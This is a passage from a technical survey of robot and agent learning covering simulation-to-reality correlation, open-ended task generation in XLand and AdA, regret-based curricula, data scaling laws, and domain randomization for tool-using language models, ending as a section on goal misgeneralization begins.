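These projects make physical testing more reliable, but they compare complete systems that differ in many ways. To measure the effect of randomization, a team would have to submit two versions of the same policy, one trained with randomization and one without.

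### Predicting real results from simulation

Simulated tests are much cheaper, but they are useful only if they predict which policy will do better on the robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed measuring this with an ordinary correlation. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over all policies, the measure is

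$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

A correlation near 1 between simulated and real scores means that policies with higher simulated scores also tend to have higher real scores, and a correlation near 0 means that simulated scores don't help predict real ones. The correlation doesn't measure how much scores drop from simulation to reality. Three policies that score 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation and 50%, 40% and 30% in reality have a correlation of 1, although each loses 40 percentage points.

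Kadian and colleagues scanned a room with cardboard obstacles into a simulator. They ran nine navigation models 45 times each in the simulator and on a real wheeled robot, which took 40.5 hours. With the settings of a 2019 simulation contest, success rates in the simulator and on the real robot had a correlation of only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, partly because the models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls, whereas the real robot stopped when it hit one.

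The team then tried combinations of sliding and motion noise, and the best one raised the correlation to 0.844. They chose it using the same nine models and room, so 0.844 may overstate how well the simulator would predict the results of new models.

Four studies measure how closely simulated results agree with real ones for robots that handle objects. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated picking with 752 real picking tests from RoboArena. *H2RBench* (2026) covers four methods of learning from human demonstrations, each on four tasks. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tests three policies in four settings and also counts safety violations. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compares how nine models rank on a simulated benchmark and on its real counterpart.

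| Study | What it compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking success | 0.96 |
| *H2RBench* | 16 pairs of method and task, robot data only | 0.971 |
| *H2RBench* | The same, with human demonstrations added | 0.894 |
| *MANIGUARD* | Task success, 12 pairs of policy and setting | 0.91 |
| *MANIGUARD* | Safety violations, the same pairs | 0.09 |
| *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* | Rankings of nine models on three measures | 0.18 to 0.58 |

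Some of the high correlations are easier to reach than they seem, because a study that pools several tasks will find a high correlation if some tasks are easy and others hard in both simulation and reality, even if the simulator doesn't rank the policies correctly. *MANIGUARD* checked the rankings separately and found that its three policies ranked in the same order in simulation and reality in all four settings. Agreement in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* was weak, especially for tasks that need precise alignment or complex interaction, where errors in simulated contact matter most.

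Relying on one measure can be misleading. In *MANIGUARD*, a policy's success in simulation predicted its success on real robots well, but its safety violations in simulation barely predicted those on real robots.

Rankings also treat all mistakes alike, although swapping two nearly equal policies does little harm. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also uses the *mean maximum rank violation*. Each time the simulator misorders two policies, the penalty is the difference between their real success rates. The measure is the average of each policy's largest penalty.

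The choice of test simulator is especially important when judging randomization. An unrandomized policy has an advantage in its training simulator because it is tested under the conditions it was trained on, as OpenAI's unrandomized vision network for the Rubik's cube was. A second simulator is a better test, but if it uses the same equations as the first, as in the pendulum study by Rizvi and Tomar, it can't show how the policy handles physics that both leave out.

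Simulation can also supplement real trials. Abuelsamen describes a method that runs some trials both in simulation and on a real robot, uses them to estimate the simulator's bias, and corrects the remaining simulated results. This reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the paired outcomes are strongly correlated, but not at all when they are unrelated.

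## Do agents trained on very many generated tasks handle new ones?

Most of the training described so far varied the conditions of a single task. The robot hand turned the same cube under different friction, and the quadruped followed the same kind of command over different ground. Researchers working in virtual worlds have also varied the task itself, so a new episode can have a different goal, rules and layout. They want agents that can handle tasks they have never practised.

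### How a generator makes tasks

Nobody can write millions of tasks by hand, so a program assembles them from parts. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe XLand, a 3D virtual environment built at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Each XLand task combines three things:

- **A world**, which is a layout of floors, walls and ramps with objects placed on it. The objects come in four shapes and three colours.
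- **A game**, which gives each player a goal made of relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing". In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is to stay out of the opponent's sight.
- **Other players**, whose skill affects how hard the game is.

A grid of nine by nine tiles allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts, and the relations can be combined into more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), training used about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds, which could be paired in 2.8 billion ways. Each agent in the final round trained on 3.4 million tasks, equal to about 0.1% of the possible pairings. A task can therefore be new to an agent that has already practised with every part of it.

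"Unseen" can also mean something more demanding, such as a maze much larger than any in training, a hand-written task that the generator would almost never produce, or an environment with different physics and controls. Success on new combinations of familiar parts is the weakest evidence of general ability and the easiest to collect. XLand's main test set provides this kind of evidence, with 11,746 tasks whose games were kept out of training. Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of which lie outside what the generator normally makes.

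### Training in XLand

An XLand agent sees the world in first person and receives its goal as an input. It earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the goal holds, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. It doesn't observe the reward, so it has to recognize success from what it sees. Each agent in the final round trained for 200 billion steps, or about 845 years of play.

At any point in training, most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Before using a task, the program runs the agent and a random policy on it ten times each. It keeps the task only if the agent rarely scores high but usually beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly. Automatic domain randomization similarly adjusts the range of simulated physics to what a policy can handle.

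Several agents train side by side with different thresholds for these tests. When one agent clearly outperforms another, the program replaces the weaker agent's network and thresholds with the stronger agent's, then changes the thresholds slightly. DeepMind trained five generations this way, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The first two generations earned reward for changing whether the goal was met, so after reaching a goal they had to undo it to earn more. This encouraged them to explore.

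In a comparison based on the third generation, removing task selection lowered the agent's score on its weaker games by about 65%. Early in training, agents without either task selection or the exploration reward learned nothing useful.

### Scoring thousands of different games

Rewards aren't comparable between games, because holding the goal for 800 steps might be mediocre in an easy game and 50 steps might be excellent in a hard one. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's score on each game by the score of the best known mixture of trained agents. They then calculate every percentile of these normalized scores from the 0th to the 50th. The 10th percentile is the score that an agent matches or exceeds in 90% of games.

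One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile and higher at one or more. Suppose agent A scores 30% at the 10th percentile and 90% at the median, while agent B scores 10% and 110%. Neither counts as better, because B's higher median doesn't make up for its lower scores on hard games.

The final agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. A score above 100% means that it beat the reference agents, though it may still have played imperfectly. It earned some reward in 95% of test tasks, and the rest were impossible even for people. Because a single rewarded step out of 900 counts as "some reward", the 95% figure only measures how often the agent avoided complete failure.

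### Tasks written by people

On the hand-written tasks, which included capture the flag and hide and seek, the final agent averaged 585 points out of 900. In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, although training worlds always had a way up. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. DeepMind says such behaviour often appears accidental but occurs consistently.

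The agent failed other hand-written tasks completely. It couldn't build several ramps in a row. When it had to bridge a chasm, it fell in and stayed there. No training world had a pit without an exit, so training had never penalized falling into one. In another task, the second player followed the agent, and the agent had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent needed to experiment with how the other player reacted, but it didn't.

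### Choosing tasks by regret

XLand's three tests need hand-picked starting thresholds. A more general way to choose tasks is by *regret*. The agent's regret on a task (also called a *level*) is the best possible return there minus the agent's return. This is the same shortfall as in the theorems on latent MDPs, applied to a level.

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal in a maze and earns more for getting there sooner:

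| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Wall with a way round it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Uniform sampling spends a third of training on each level. An adversary that minimizes the agent's return picks the sealed goal, where the agent can't learn anything, while one that maximizes regret picks the wall with a way round it. Once the agent learns to go round the wall, its regret there falls and the adversary has to find a harder level.

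Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned this into a training method called PAIRED. Since nobody knows the best possible return in advance, they train a second agent, the *antagonist*, and estimate regret as

$$\max_{\tau^A}U(\tau^A)-\mathbb E_{\tau^P}\left[U(\tau^P)\right],$$

the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the main agent's average return. A third network builds the levels and earns this difference as its reward. A sealed goal earns it nothing, because both agents fail.

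If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the main agent nor the pair working against it can gain by changing strategy, the main agent's policy minimizes its largest regret over all levels. Dennis and colleagues prove that such a policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some policy can do so and that success and failure are clearly separated. As with other adversarial methods, though, training may never reach that equilibrium.

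In Labyrinth, a test maze designed by people, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary that minimized their return and none for agents trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, also designed by people, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Placing blocks at random almost never produces corridors, so agents trained on random layouts had little practice with them.

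Training a network to build levels is difficult. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) instead generates levels at random, scores each one by how much the agent could still learn from it, and replays those with high scores. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added level editing with a method called ACCEL. It starts with simple levels such as empty rooms, makes small changes to levels with high estimated regret, and keeps the changed levels whose estimated regret is also high. The levels grow more complex as the agent improves.

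On mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than those in training, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time and replay agents 25%, while agents trained with the other methods failed. Successful agents roughly kept to the left-hand wall, a rule that solves such mazes at any size. Transfer to a new kind of obstacle was weaker. A simulated two-legged walker trained with ACCEL on stumps, gaps and rough ground crossed rough test terrain in 73% of trials, but crossed stairs, which were not in its training, in 12%. With replay, the rates were 23% and 2%.

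### The difficulty of estimating regret

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If the antagonist also earns 0.2 at the wall, the estimated regret is zero, so PAIRED scores a useful level as worthless.

Replay methods avoid a second agent by using the training algorithm's own predictions. If $V$ predicts the future return from a state, then

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

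is positive when a step turns out better than predicted. From each step onward, ACCEL adds up these differences, with less weight on later ones:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. It replaces negative totals with zero, and the level's score is the average over the episode. An agent that sometimes does better than predicted can probably improve. But a level with random rewards also keeps producing good surprises, even when the agent has nothing left to learn there.

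*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that sparse rewards make such scores noisy, so it is hard to identify the levels just beyond the agent's ability. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current estimates of regret miss challenging levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. Their estimate outperformed the existing ones.

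*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) does not use regret and instead favours levels that the agent sometimes solves. A simple score of this kind multiplies the success rate by the failure rate. A level that the agent solves a quarter of the time scores $0.25\times0.75\approx0.19$, while one that it always or never solves scores zero. Computing this score doesn't require an estimate of the best possible return, but the score can't distinguish an impossible level from a possible one that the agent hasn't solved yet.

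Choosing levels by regret can stall training even when regret is computed exactly. The robot described earlier can't tell which of two paths is icy. If it picks a side at random, its regret is 0.5 whichever path has the ice, and practice can't lower both figures. Training that always picks the level with the highest regret would never choose a third level with a regret of 0.3, even though practice could remove that regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this problem regret stagnation. It proposes holding the agent's behaviour fixed on the levels it already handles as well as it can, then minimizing the worst regret on the others.

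Task selection also complicates training because, as *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out, the agent's results determine its next tasks, and those tasks determine how it changes.

### AdA: learning a new task in a few attempts

The first XLand agents had to act well on their first attempt. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA to improve over several attempts. They extended XLand with rules that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere is next to a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. These rules are often hidden from the agent, and some destroy objects it needs, so it has to experiment to find out what works.

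Every task gives AdA a series of trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. It can therefore use what it discovers in the first trial to earn reward in later ones, which encourages it to experiment early. This is the kind of adaptive behaviour that a latent MDP rewards, except that the rules are unknown instead of the friction.

AdA's memory is a transformer that covers about 1,800 past steps. An ordinary recurrent network couldn't adapt in these tasks, but it reached most of the transformer's performance when given a mechanism for looking back at stored moments. Unlike the earlier XLand agents, AdA observes its reward, so it can tell directly whether an experiment worked.

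Bauer and colleagues chose tasks using level replay. They scored each task only on its last trial, since early trials produce large prediction errors simply because the agent is still exploring. Both replay and a filter like the original XLand tests did much better than uniform sampling, and replay did best, particularly when the agent had many trials.

Large networks also needed a teacher. For its first four billion training steps, AdA learned both from reward and by imitating a smaller trained agent. Without this teacher, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. Unlike the teachers used for legged robots, this one had no privileged information. The single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which took five weeks including the teacher's training.

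On 1,000 new tasks from the generator, additional trials improved AdA's score in over 80% of cases. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks. After practising on 23 other tasks, each person attempted each test task with a set number of trials, between one and eight, which gave about 19 results for each combination of task and trial count. AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the people's, which suggests that it adapts at a similar speed. Their absolute scores can be compared less reliably, because lag in the game may have lowered the people's. AdA failed a task that people solved, which required using one object to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

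The team also varied the training set-up:

| Change | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 25 billion available tasks instead of 200 million | Higher scores, with a larger gain for the larger network |
| Simpler training tasks | Less benefit from a larger network |
| Transformer enlarged from 6 to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, especially with more trials |
| Memory lengthened from 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, even when a shorter memory could hold the whole episode |
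| Up to 24 trials per training episode instead of 6 | Improvement continued over episodes of more than 30 minutes |

Each comparison used one random seed, although the team reports little variation between seeds. The larger task pool had more worlds as well as more games, so the experiment doesn't show which helped. The test tasks also came from the same generator as the training tasks, so these gains don't show how well the agents would do on tasks from other sources.

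### Generated physics and generated worlds

Later projects have taken the approach beyond XLand. *Kinetix* (2024) applies it to physics-based control tasks, and *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a general-purpose agent for virtual worlds. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* tests how well its agents transfer to tasks designed by people and to randomly generated ones at several levels of complexity.

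Another approach replaces the hand-built generator with a *world model*, a network that predicts what an agent will see after each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term also covers video generators and learned simulators. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues for training agents in world models when real actions are expensive, as in robotics and laboratory science. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) combines a world model with level replay, so the agent revisits the imagined situations it can learn most from.

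A world model removes the need to list every object and rule, but it brings back the problem of simulator errors. A model trained on too few collisions may let the agent walk through a wall, and an agent trained in that model can learn to rely on doing so.

### Does the generator set the limits?

Some evidence suggests that varied tasks teach skills that aren't specific to any one task. When Stooke and colleagues changed an agent's goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training, the agent did almost as well as one that had the new goal from the start. AdA could use a demonstration in its first trial to do better in later ones, although it had seen none in training. The wall-following rule is another example, since it doesn't depend on any particular maze.

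The failures, however, match what the generators left out or rarely produced, such as pits without exits, objects used as tools, and stairs. Human demonstrations didn't overcome these gaps in AdA's training. The XLand and AdA tests also kept the same controls, basic physics and kinds of object, so they provide little evidence of whether the agents could handle a different environment. Generating more tasks covers more combinations of the generator's existing parts but can't add new ones.

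Broad training can still make a missing skill quicker to learn. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the XLand agent earned 39% of the maximum reward with no practice and 77% after half an hour of further training on each task. An agent trained from scratch for the same half hour earned 9%. The further training also taught the XLand agent to lead the other player to the right floor in an easy version of that task. But that half hour included 100 million steps, or about five months of play at normal speed, far more practice than most real robots could get.

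## How does performance grow with the number of training environments?

The XLand agent AdA scored higher on new tasks when it was trained on a larger pool of tasks. Comparing two pool sizes is not enough to predict the effect of a further increase, so researchers train agents on sets of several different sizes and fit a curve to the results.

### Power laws

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a system's performance to the amount of something used in training. The usual form is a power law. If $N$ is the number of training environments and $E$ is the error in new ones, then

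$$E(N)=a\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $a$ and $\alpha$ come from the fit. With $\alpha=0.5$, quadrupling $N$ halves the error. If the error is 0.4 with 10 environments, it is 0.2 with 40, 0.1 with 160 and 0.05 with 640. Each halving therefore takes four times as many additional environments as the one before. In general, $N$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/\alpha}$ to halve the error, which is 2 for $\alpha=1$ and 16 for $\alpha=0.25$. Plotted on logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

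### Counting environments separately from data

If a team records 100 demonstrations in each room, going from 4 rooms to 16 also raises the number of demonstrations from 400 to 1,600, so either increase could explain a better result. To separate the two effects, the team also has to train on 400 demonstrations spread over 16 rooms and on 1,600 from 4 rooms. The same problem arises in simulation, where a program can produce billions of steps of experience from a single layout.

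Some early measurements of this relationship came from video games with automatically generated levels. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels of a platform game called CoinRun, giving each agent the same total amount of practice. The gap between scores on training levels and new levels shrank as the sets grew, but did not close even at 16,000 levels. The team's later benchmark, Procgen, covered 16 games, and in some of them agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

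### Thirty-two places and thirty-two objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how a real robot arm's performance grows with the number of training environments. It used imitation learning without a simulator. People recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and the arm ran more than 15,000 trials.

In one task, the arm picks up a computer mouse and puts it on a mouse pad. The team recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different mouse and pad in each, and about 111 per place were usable. They then trained policies on subsets of the places and of the demonstrations. Testers scored each step of the task, with 1 as the best possible total. Each score below is an average over 40 trials with new mice, five in each of eight new places:

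| Training places | 28 demonstrations per place | 56 per place | 111 per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Adding places raised scores in every column, while doubling the demonstrations per place from 56 to 111 hardly changed any score. Four of these policies each trained on about 450 demonstrations in total. They scored 0.39 with 4 places, 0.57 with 8, 0.75 with 16 and 0.85 with 32, where each place supplied only about 14 demonstrations.

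Using very few demonstrations did lower performance. With three or four from each of the 32 places, the score was 0.70. The team recommends about 50 demonstrations per place for tasks of similar difficulty.

New places also helped more than new objects in the same place. In a separate batch of tests, training with four mice in one place gave a score of 0.31, while training in four places with one mouse each gave 0.58. In the other main task, pouring from a bottle into a mug, the corresponding scores were 0.36 and 0.46.

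The team fitted a power law to the gap between each score and the maximum of 1, using all the demonstrations from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places or objects:

| What increased | Task | Exponent $\alpha$ | Growth needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one place | Pouring | 0.703 | 2.7 times |
| Objects, in one place | Mouse | 0.697 | 2.7 times |
| Places, with one object | Pouring | 0.844 | 2.3 times |
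| Places, with one object | Mouse | 0.466 | 4.4 times |
| Both together | Pouring | 0.579 | 3.3 times |
| Both together | Mouse | 0.683 | 2.8 times |

The points lie close to straight lines on logarithmic axes, but the slopes for environments differ considerably between the two tasks. The team found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations, because the score soon levelled off.

As a check, four people spent an afternoon recording two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. In eight new places, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of trials for towel folding and 90% for unplugging the charger. Towel folding succeeded in only 60% of trials in two of those eight places.

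For each starting position, the testers ran the policies in a random order and scored them blind. But each score in the table comes from one trained policy and one selection of places, and the larger sets contain the smaller ones, so the results don't show how much a different selection would change the curve.

### A thousand robot bodies

Researchers can also vary the robot in simulation. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 walking robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods (six-legged robots). The robots differ in the size of their parts, the number of knees per leg and the range of their joints.

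The researchers trained a separate expert for each robot by reinforcement learning with domain randomization, which took about five days on 160 GPUs. They then trained one policy to copy the experts' actions. Its inputs include a description of every joint, so it can control robots with different numbers of joints. They kept a fifth of the robots for testing and trained policies on between 5% and 100% of the rest.

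Within each class, training on 100% of the training robots instead of 5% raised the reward on new robots by up to a factor of two. For quadrupeds and hexapods, the improvement levelled off at about 100 robots. For humanoids, which fall more easily, the reward kept rising until all the training robots were used. With all three classes together, the average reward rose from 18 to nearly 30.

To separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data, the team also kept only 5% of the robots and increased the number of recordings from each. Performance was near its peak with four times as much data and barely improved after that. This resembles the result for places, where additional demonstrations soon stopped helping.

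The policy trained on 817 bodies also controlled two real robots without further training. Neither robot was in the training set, though robots with similar structures were. The Unitree Go2, a quadruped, walked on grass, cobblestones and gravel, although all the simulated ground was flat. It settled into a stable limp when the researchers restricted one rear knee. The Unitree H1, a humanoid, walked on a laboratory floor, but less well.

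Despite its title, the work does not fit an exponent to its results. The curves show that more bodies help and where the benefit fades, but they give no formula for predicting the reward with 10,000 bodies. The generator kept mass distribution, joint damping and motor type fixed within each class, so the number of bodies doesn't measure variety in those properties.

### Which kinds of variety help?

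A robot may learn less from a hundred rooms that differ only in wall colour than from ten with different furniture. This matters for *co-training*, in which a team combines a few demonstrations of its own task with a large existing dataset. Lin, Arora and colleagues write in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* that large robot policies still generalize poorly because the available robot data cover too few conditions.

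Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*, tested this in simulation. The robot had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. The large dataset matched the target task in everything except one factor, such as camera position. The researchers then compared a version with little variety and one in which that factor varied widely:

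| Factor that didn't match | Target demonstrations only | With low-variety data | With that factor varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 17% | 43% | 90% |
| Position of objects | 10% | 27% | 57% |
| Texture of the table | 43% | 67% | 83% |
| Texture of the objects | 30% | 93% | 90% |

Varying the camera position also raised success under other mismatches, from 27% to 47% when the objects' positions didn't match and from 67% to 80% when the table's texture didn't.

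Object texture made almost no difference, although varied textures were essential for the object detector of Tobin and colleagues. That detector trained without any pictures of the real scene, while the robot in this experiment had demonstrations of the target task, which showed what the bowl looked like. The experiment also kept lighting and materials fixed.

More varied training data can also reduce performance. Saxena and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm by combining 20 to 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks with DROID, a large dataset recorded by several laboratories. Policies trained on the target demonstrations alone succeeded in 5% to 60% of trials across the tasks, but adding all of DROID made them fail every trial. The team also tried two selections of DROID recordings with relevant objects and similar camera or object positions. On every task, the better of the two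 selections beat the target demonstrations alone, and success at serving a snack rose from 5% to 85%.

He and Xu use *negative transfer* to mean that additional data make a policy worse than one trained on the target data alone. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such mixed data destabilize training and teach irrelevant movements. A failure on every task may also depend on the training method, such as how much weight it gave the few target demonstrations. He and Xu note that changing the proportions of a mixture can substantially alter success. Pooled data can also teach shortcuts.

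### When does a network stop recalling its training tasks?

A power law describes steady improvement, but training on more tasks can also change the kind of solution a network learns. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a regression problem simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answers.

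Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. A transformer receives up to 16 examples, each an input $x$ and an output $y=w^{\top}x$ plus noise, and predicts the output for each new input. Its weights stay fixed during prediction, so it has to infer the task from the examples. Training uses $M$ different tasks, and the test uses new ones drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution.

One strategy is to recall the training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

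$$\hat w_{\text{recall}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\right)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. The other strategy, called ridge regression, ignores the list of training tasks and fits the examples directly:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\left(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

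where $X$ and $y$ now collect all the example inputs and outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. It gives the lowest average error on new tasks.

Suppose each task is defined by a single slope, and training included only slopes of −1, 0 and 1. A new task has slope 2, and four examples at $x=1$ all give $y=2$. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, recall puts nearly all its weight on the closest training task and estimates the slope as 1.00, and more examples wouldn't help. Ridge regression estimates $8/4.25=1.88$ and gets closer to 2 with every example.

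With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it were recalling them, and it did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues gave the network more examples of each task and found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000). Just below the threshold, the extra data moved the predictions further from ridge regression and made them worse on new tasks, while above it the extra data moved them closer. Above the threshold, the network solved new tasks well but did worse on the training tasks than it would have by recalling them.

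The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It rose to about $2^{15}$ tasks with 16 numbers per task and $2^{16}$ with 32, growing slowly compared with the space of possible tasks. For a smaller network, it was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$. This fits Akkaya and colleagues' proposal, made about their robot hand, that a network learns a general method when it can't memorize every case. But limited memory doesn't fully explain the result, because the transformer also outperformed a version of recall that blurred the training tasks by the best possible amount.

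The experiment suggests that in control, more practice on a finite set of environments, such as the same 200 game levels or 32 rooms, may strengthen recall instead of general skill. This is less of a concern for a simulator that draws a new friction value for every episode, since its supply of values is practically unlimited.

The threshold itself can't serve as a target for robots. The regression tasks all have the same simple form, and the network's predictions don't affect which examples it sees. A robot's actions determine what it observes next, so it may have to explore before it can identify its situation, and a mistake can end the episode. The experiment doesn't test whether a similar threshold exists under those conditions.

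### Randomized training for tool-using language models

Language-model agents often act through *tool calls*, in which the model names a program to run and supplies its inputs. Developers usually test these agents with clear requests and reliable tools. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between such tests and real use as a reality gap.

Their benchmark applies 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 ordinary tasks, each kind based on a documented failure. Across 21 models, typing errors and rephrased text lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and distracting tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20. Misleading names or descriptions of a tool's cost or speed lowered it by about 40 points. Runtime errors, such as a tool that times out on the first call, lowered it by about 30. Larger models weren't consistently more robust.

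The team then applied domain randomization to a 3-billion-parameter model. They used an existing reinforcement-learning method with about 4,000 training samples, and changed only the samples. Training included sixteen kinds of disturbance but none of the six runtime errors.

| Training samples | Accuracy, undisturbed | Accuracy, disturbed | Loss from misleading descriptions | Loss from runtime errors |
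|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 63.8% | 40.4% | 45.0 points | 31.5 points |
| Half disturbed | 65.8% | 46.1% | 36.4 points | 23.2 points |
| All disturbed | 64.3% | 46.3% | 33.1 points | 23.1 points |

Randomization improved performance under disturbances without noticeably reducing ordinary accuracy. It also helped with runtime errors that were absent from training. After such an error, the model trained on undisturbed samples stopped without making another call in 380 cases, compared with about 240 for the fully randomized model. The fully randomized model made slightly more wrong calls, so its improvement came largely from continuing after errors.

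The benefit was smaller for kinds of disturbance absent from training. Accuracy with misleading descriptions rose from 18.8% to 23.0% when training included only altered text and distracting tools. It reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions.

For runtime errors, the training method mattered more than randomization. A version trained by imitation on undisturbed samples lost 57.7 points, while one trained by reinforcement learning without randomization lost 31.5. Robot experiments by Jin and colleagues also showed a large benefit from reinforcement learning without randomization.

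This is evidence that domain randomization can work for language models, but not that language models follow the scaling curves found in robots. Zhou and colleagues changed the share and kinds of disturbed samples, not the number of distinct tools or software environments. They tested single requests and applied randomization to only one small model. It is unclear whether the method would help the much stronger agents of late 2026, or agents that work on one task for hours.

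### How far can the curves be extended?

Among these results, only those for the number of objects and the number of places include fitted power laws, which cover 1 to 32 of each in two tasks. The curves for robot bodies cover about 40 to 817 bodies across all three classes and have no formula.

Extending the power laws to a score of 0.99 gives very different estimates of how many training places the two tasks need. For a familiar object in new places, the estimates are about 285 places for pouring and about 13,000 for the mouse. When places and objects change together, they are about 3,200 for pouring and 1,191 for the mouse. The team published the 1,191 figure as a prediction and left testing it to future work.

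The formula also assumes that the gap eventually shrinks to zero. If imprecise grippers or recordings account for a gap of 0.05, the score can't rise above 0.95, however many places the team adds. The researchers left out a term for this limit because six measurements were too few to estimate it. Three of the six curves predict a gap larger than 1 for a single place or pair, which is impossible.

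Changing the network can also shift the curve. With the same pouring data, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.90 when the team replaced a small pretrained vision network with a large one, but the large network scored 0.03 without pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* likewise reports that power laws appear in imitation learning, but their coefficients depend heavily on the task, the network's design and how it encodes its inputs.

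That work relates model size to prediction error, but a lower prediction error doesn't always mean better performance on a robot. In the pouring task, one training method predicted people's movements with less error than another (0.0049 against 0.006) but scored lower on the robot (0.72 against 0.90). A scaling law for prediction error therefore can't replace trials on a real robot.

Short extrapolations are safer than long ones. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) propose using separate curves for different factors to guide data collection. A team could use these curves to decide whether to vary the camera or the table in its next few recordings, then check the prediction before collecting more.

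## Can varied training still teach the wrong goal?

An agent can train in thousands of different environments and still learn to pursue the wrong goal. Varied training teaches it to ignore a misleading cue only if following that cue sometimes loses reward. Suppose a robot has to fetch a red cup, and the simulator varies the friction, the lighting and the kitchen's layout but always puts the cup beside the sink. A robot that goes to the sink and picks up whatever is there earns full reward in every kitchen. Training in more kitchens like these would make it better at reaching sinks but wouldn't teach it to look for the red cup.

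Missing physics isn't the problem here. The simulator could be perfect and the reward correct, and the robot would still learn the wrong rule.

### Losing a skill or pursuing another goal

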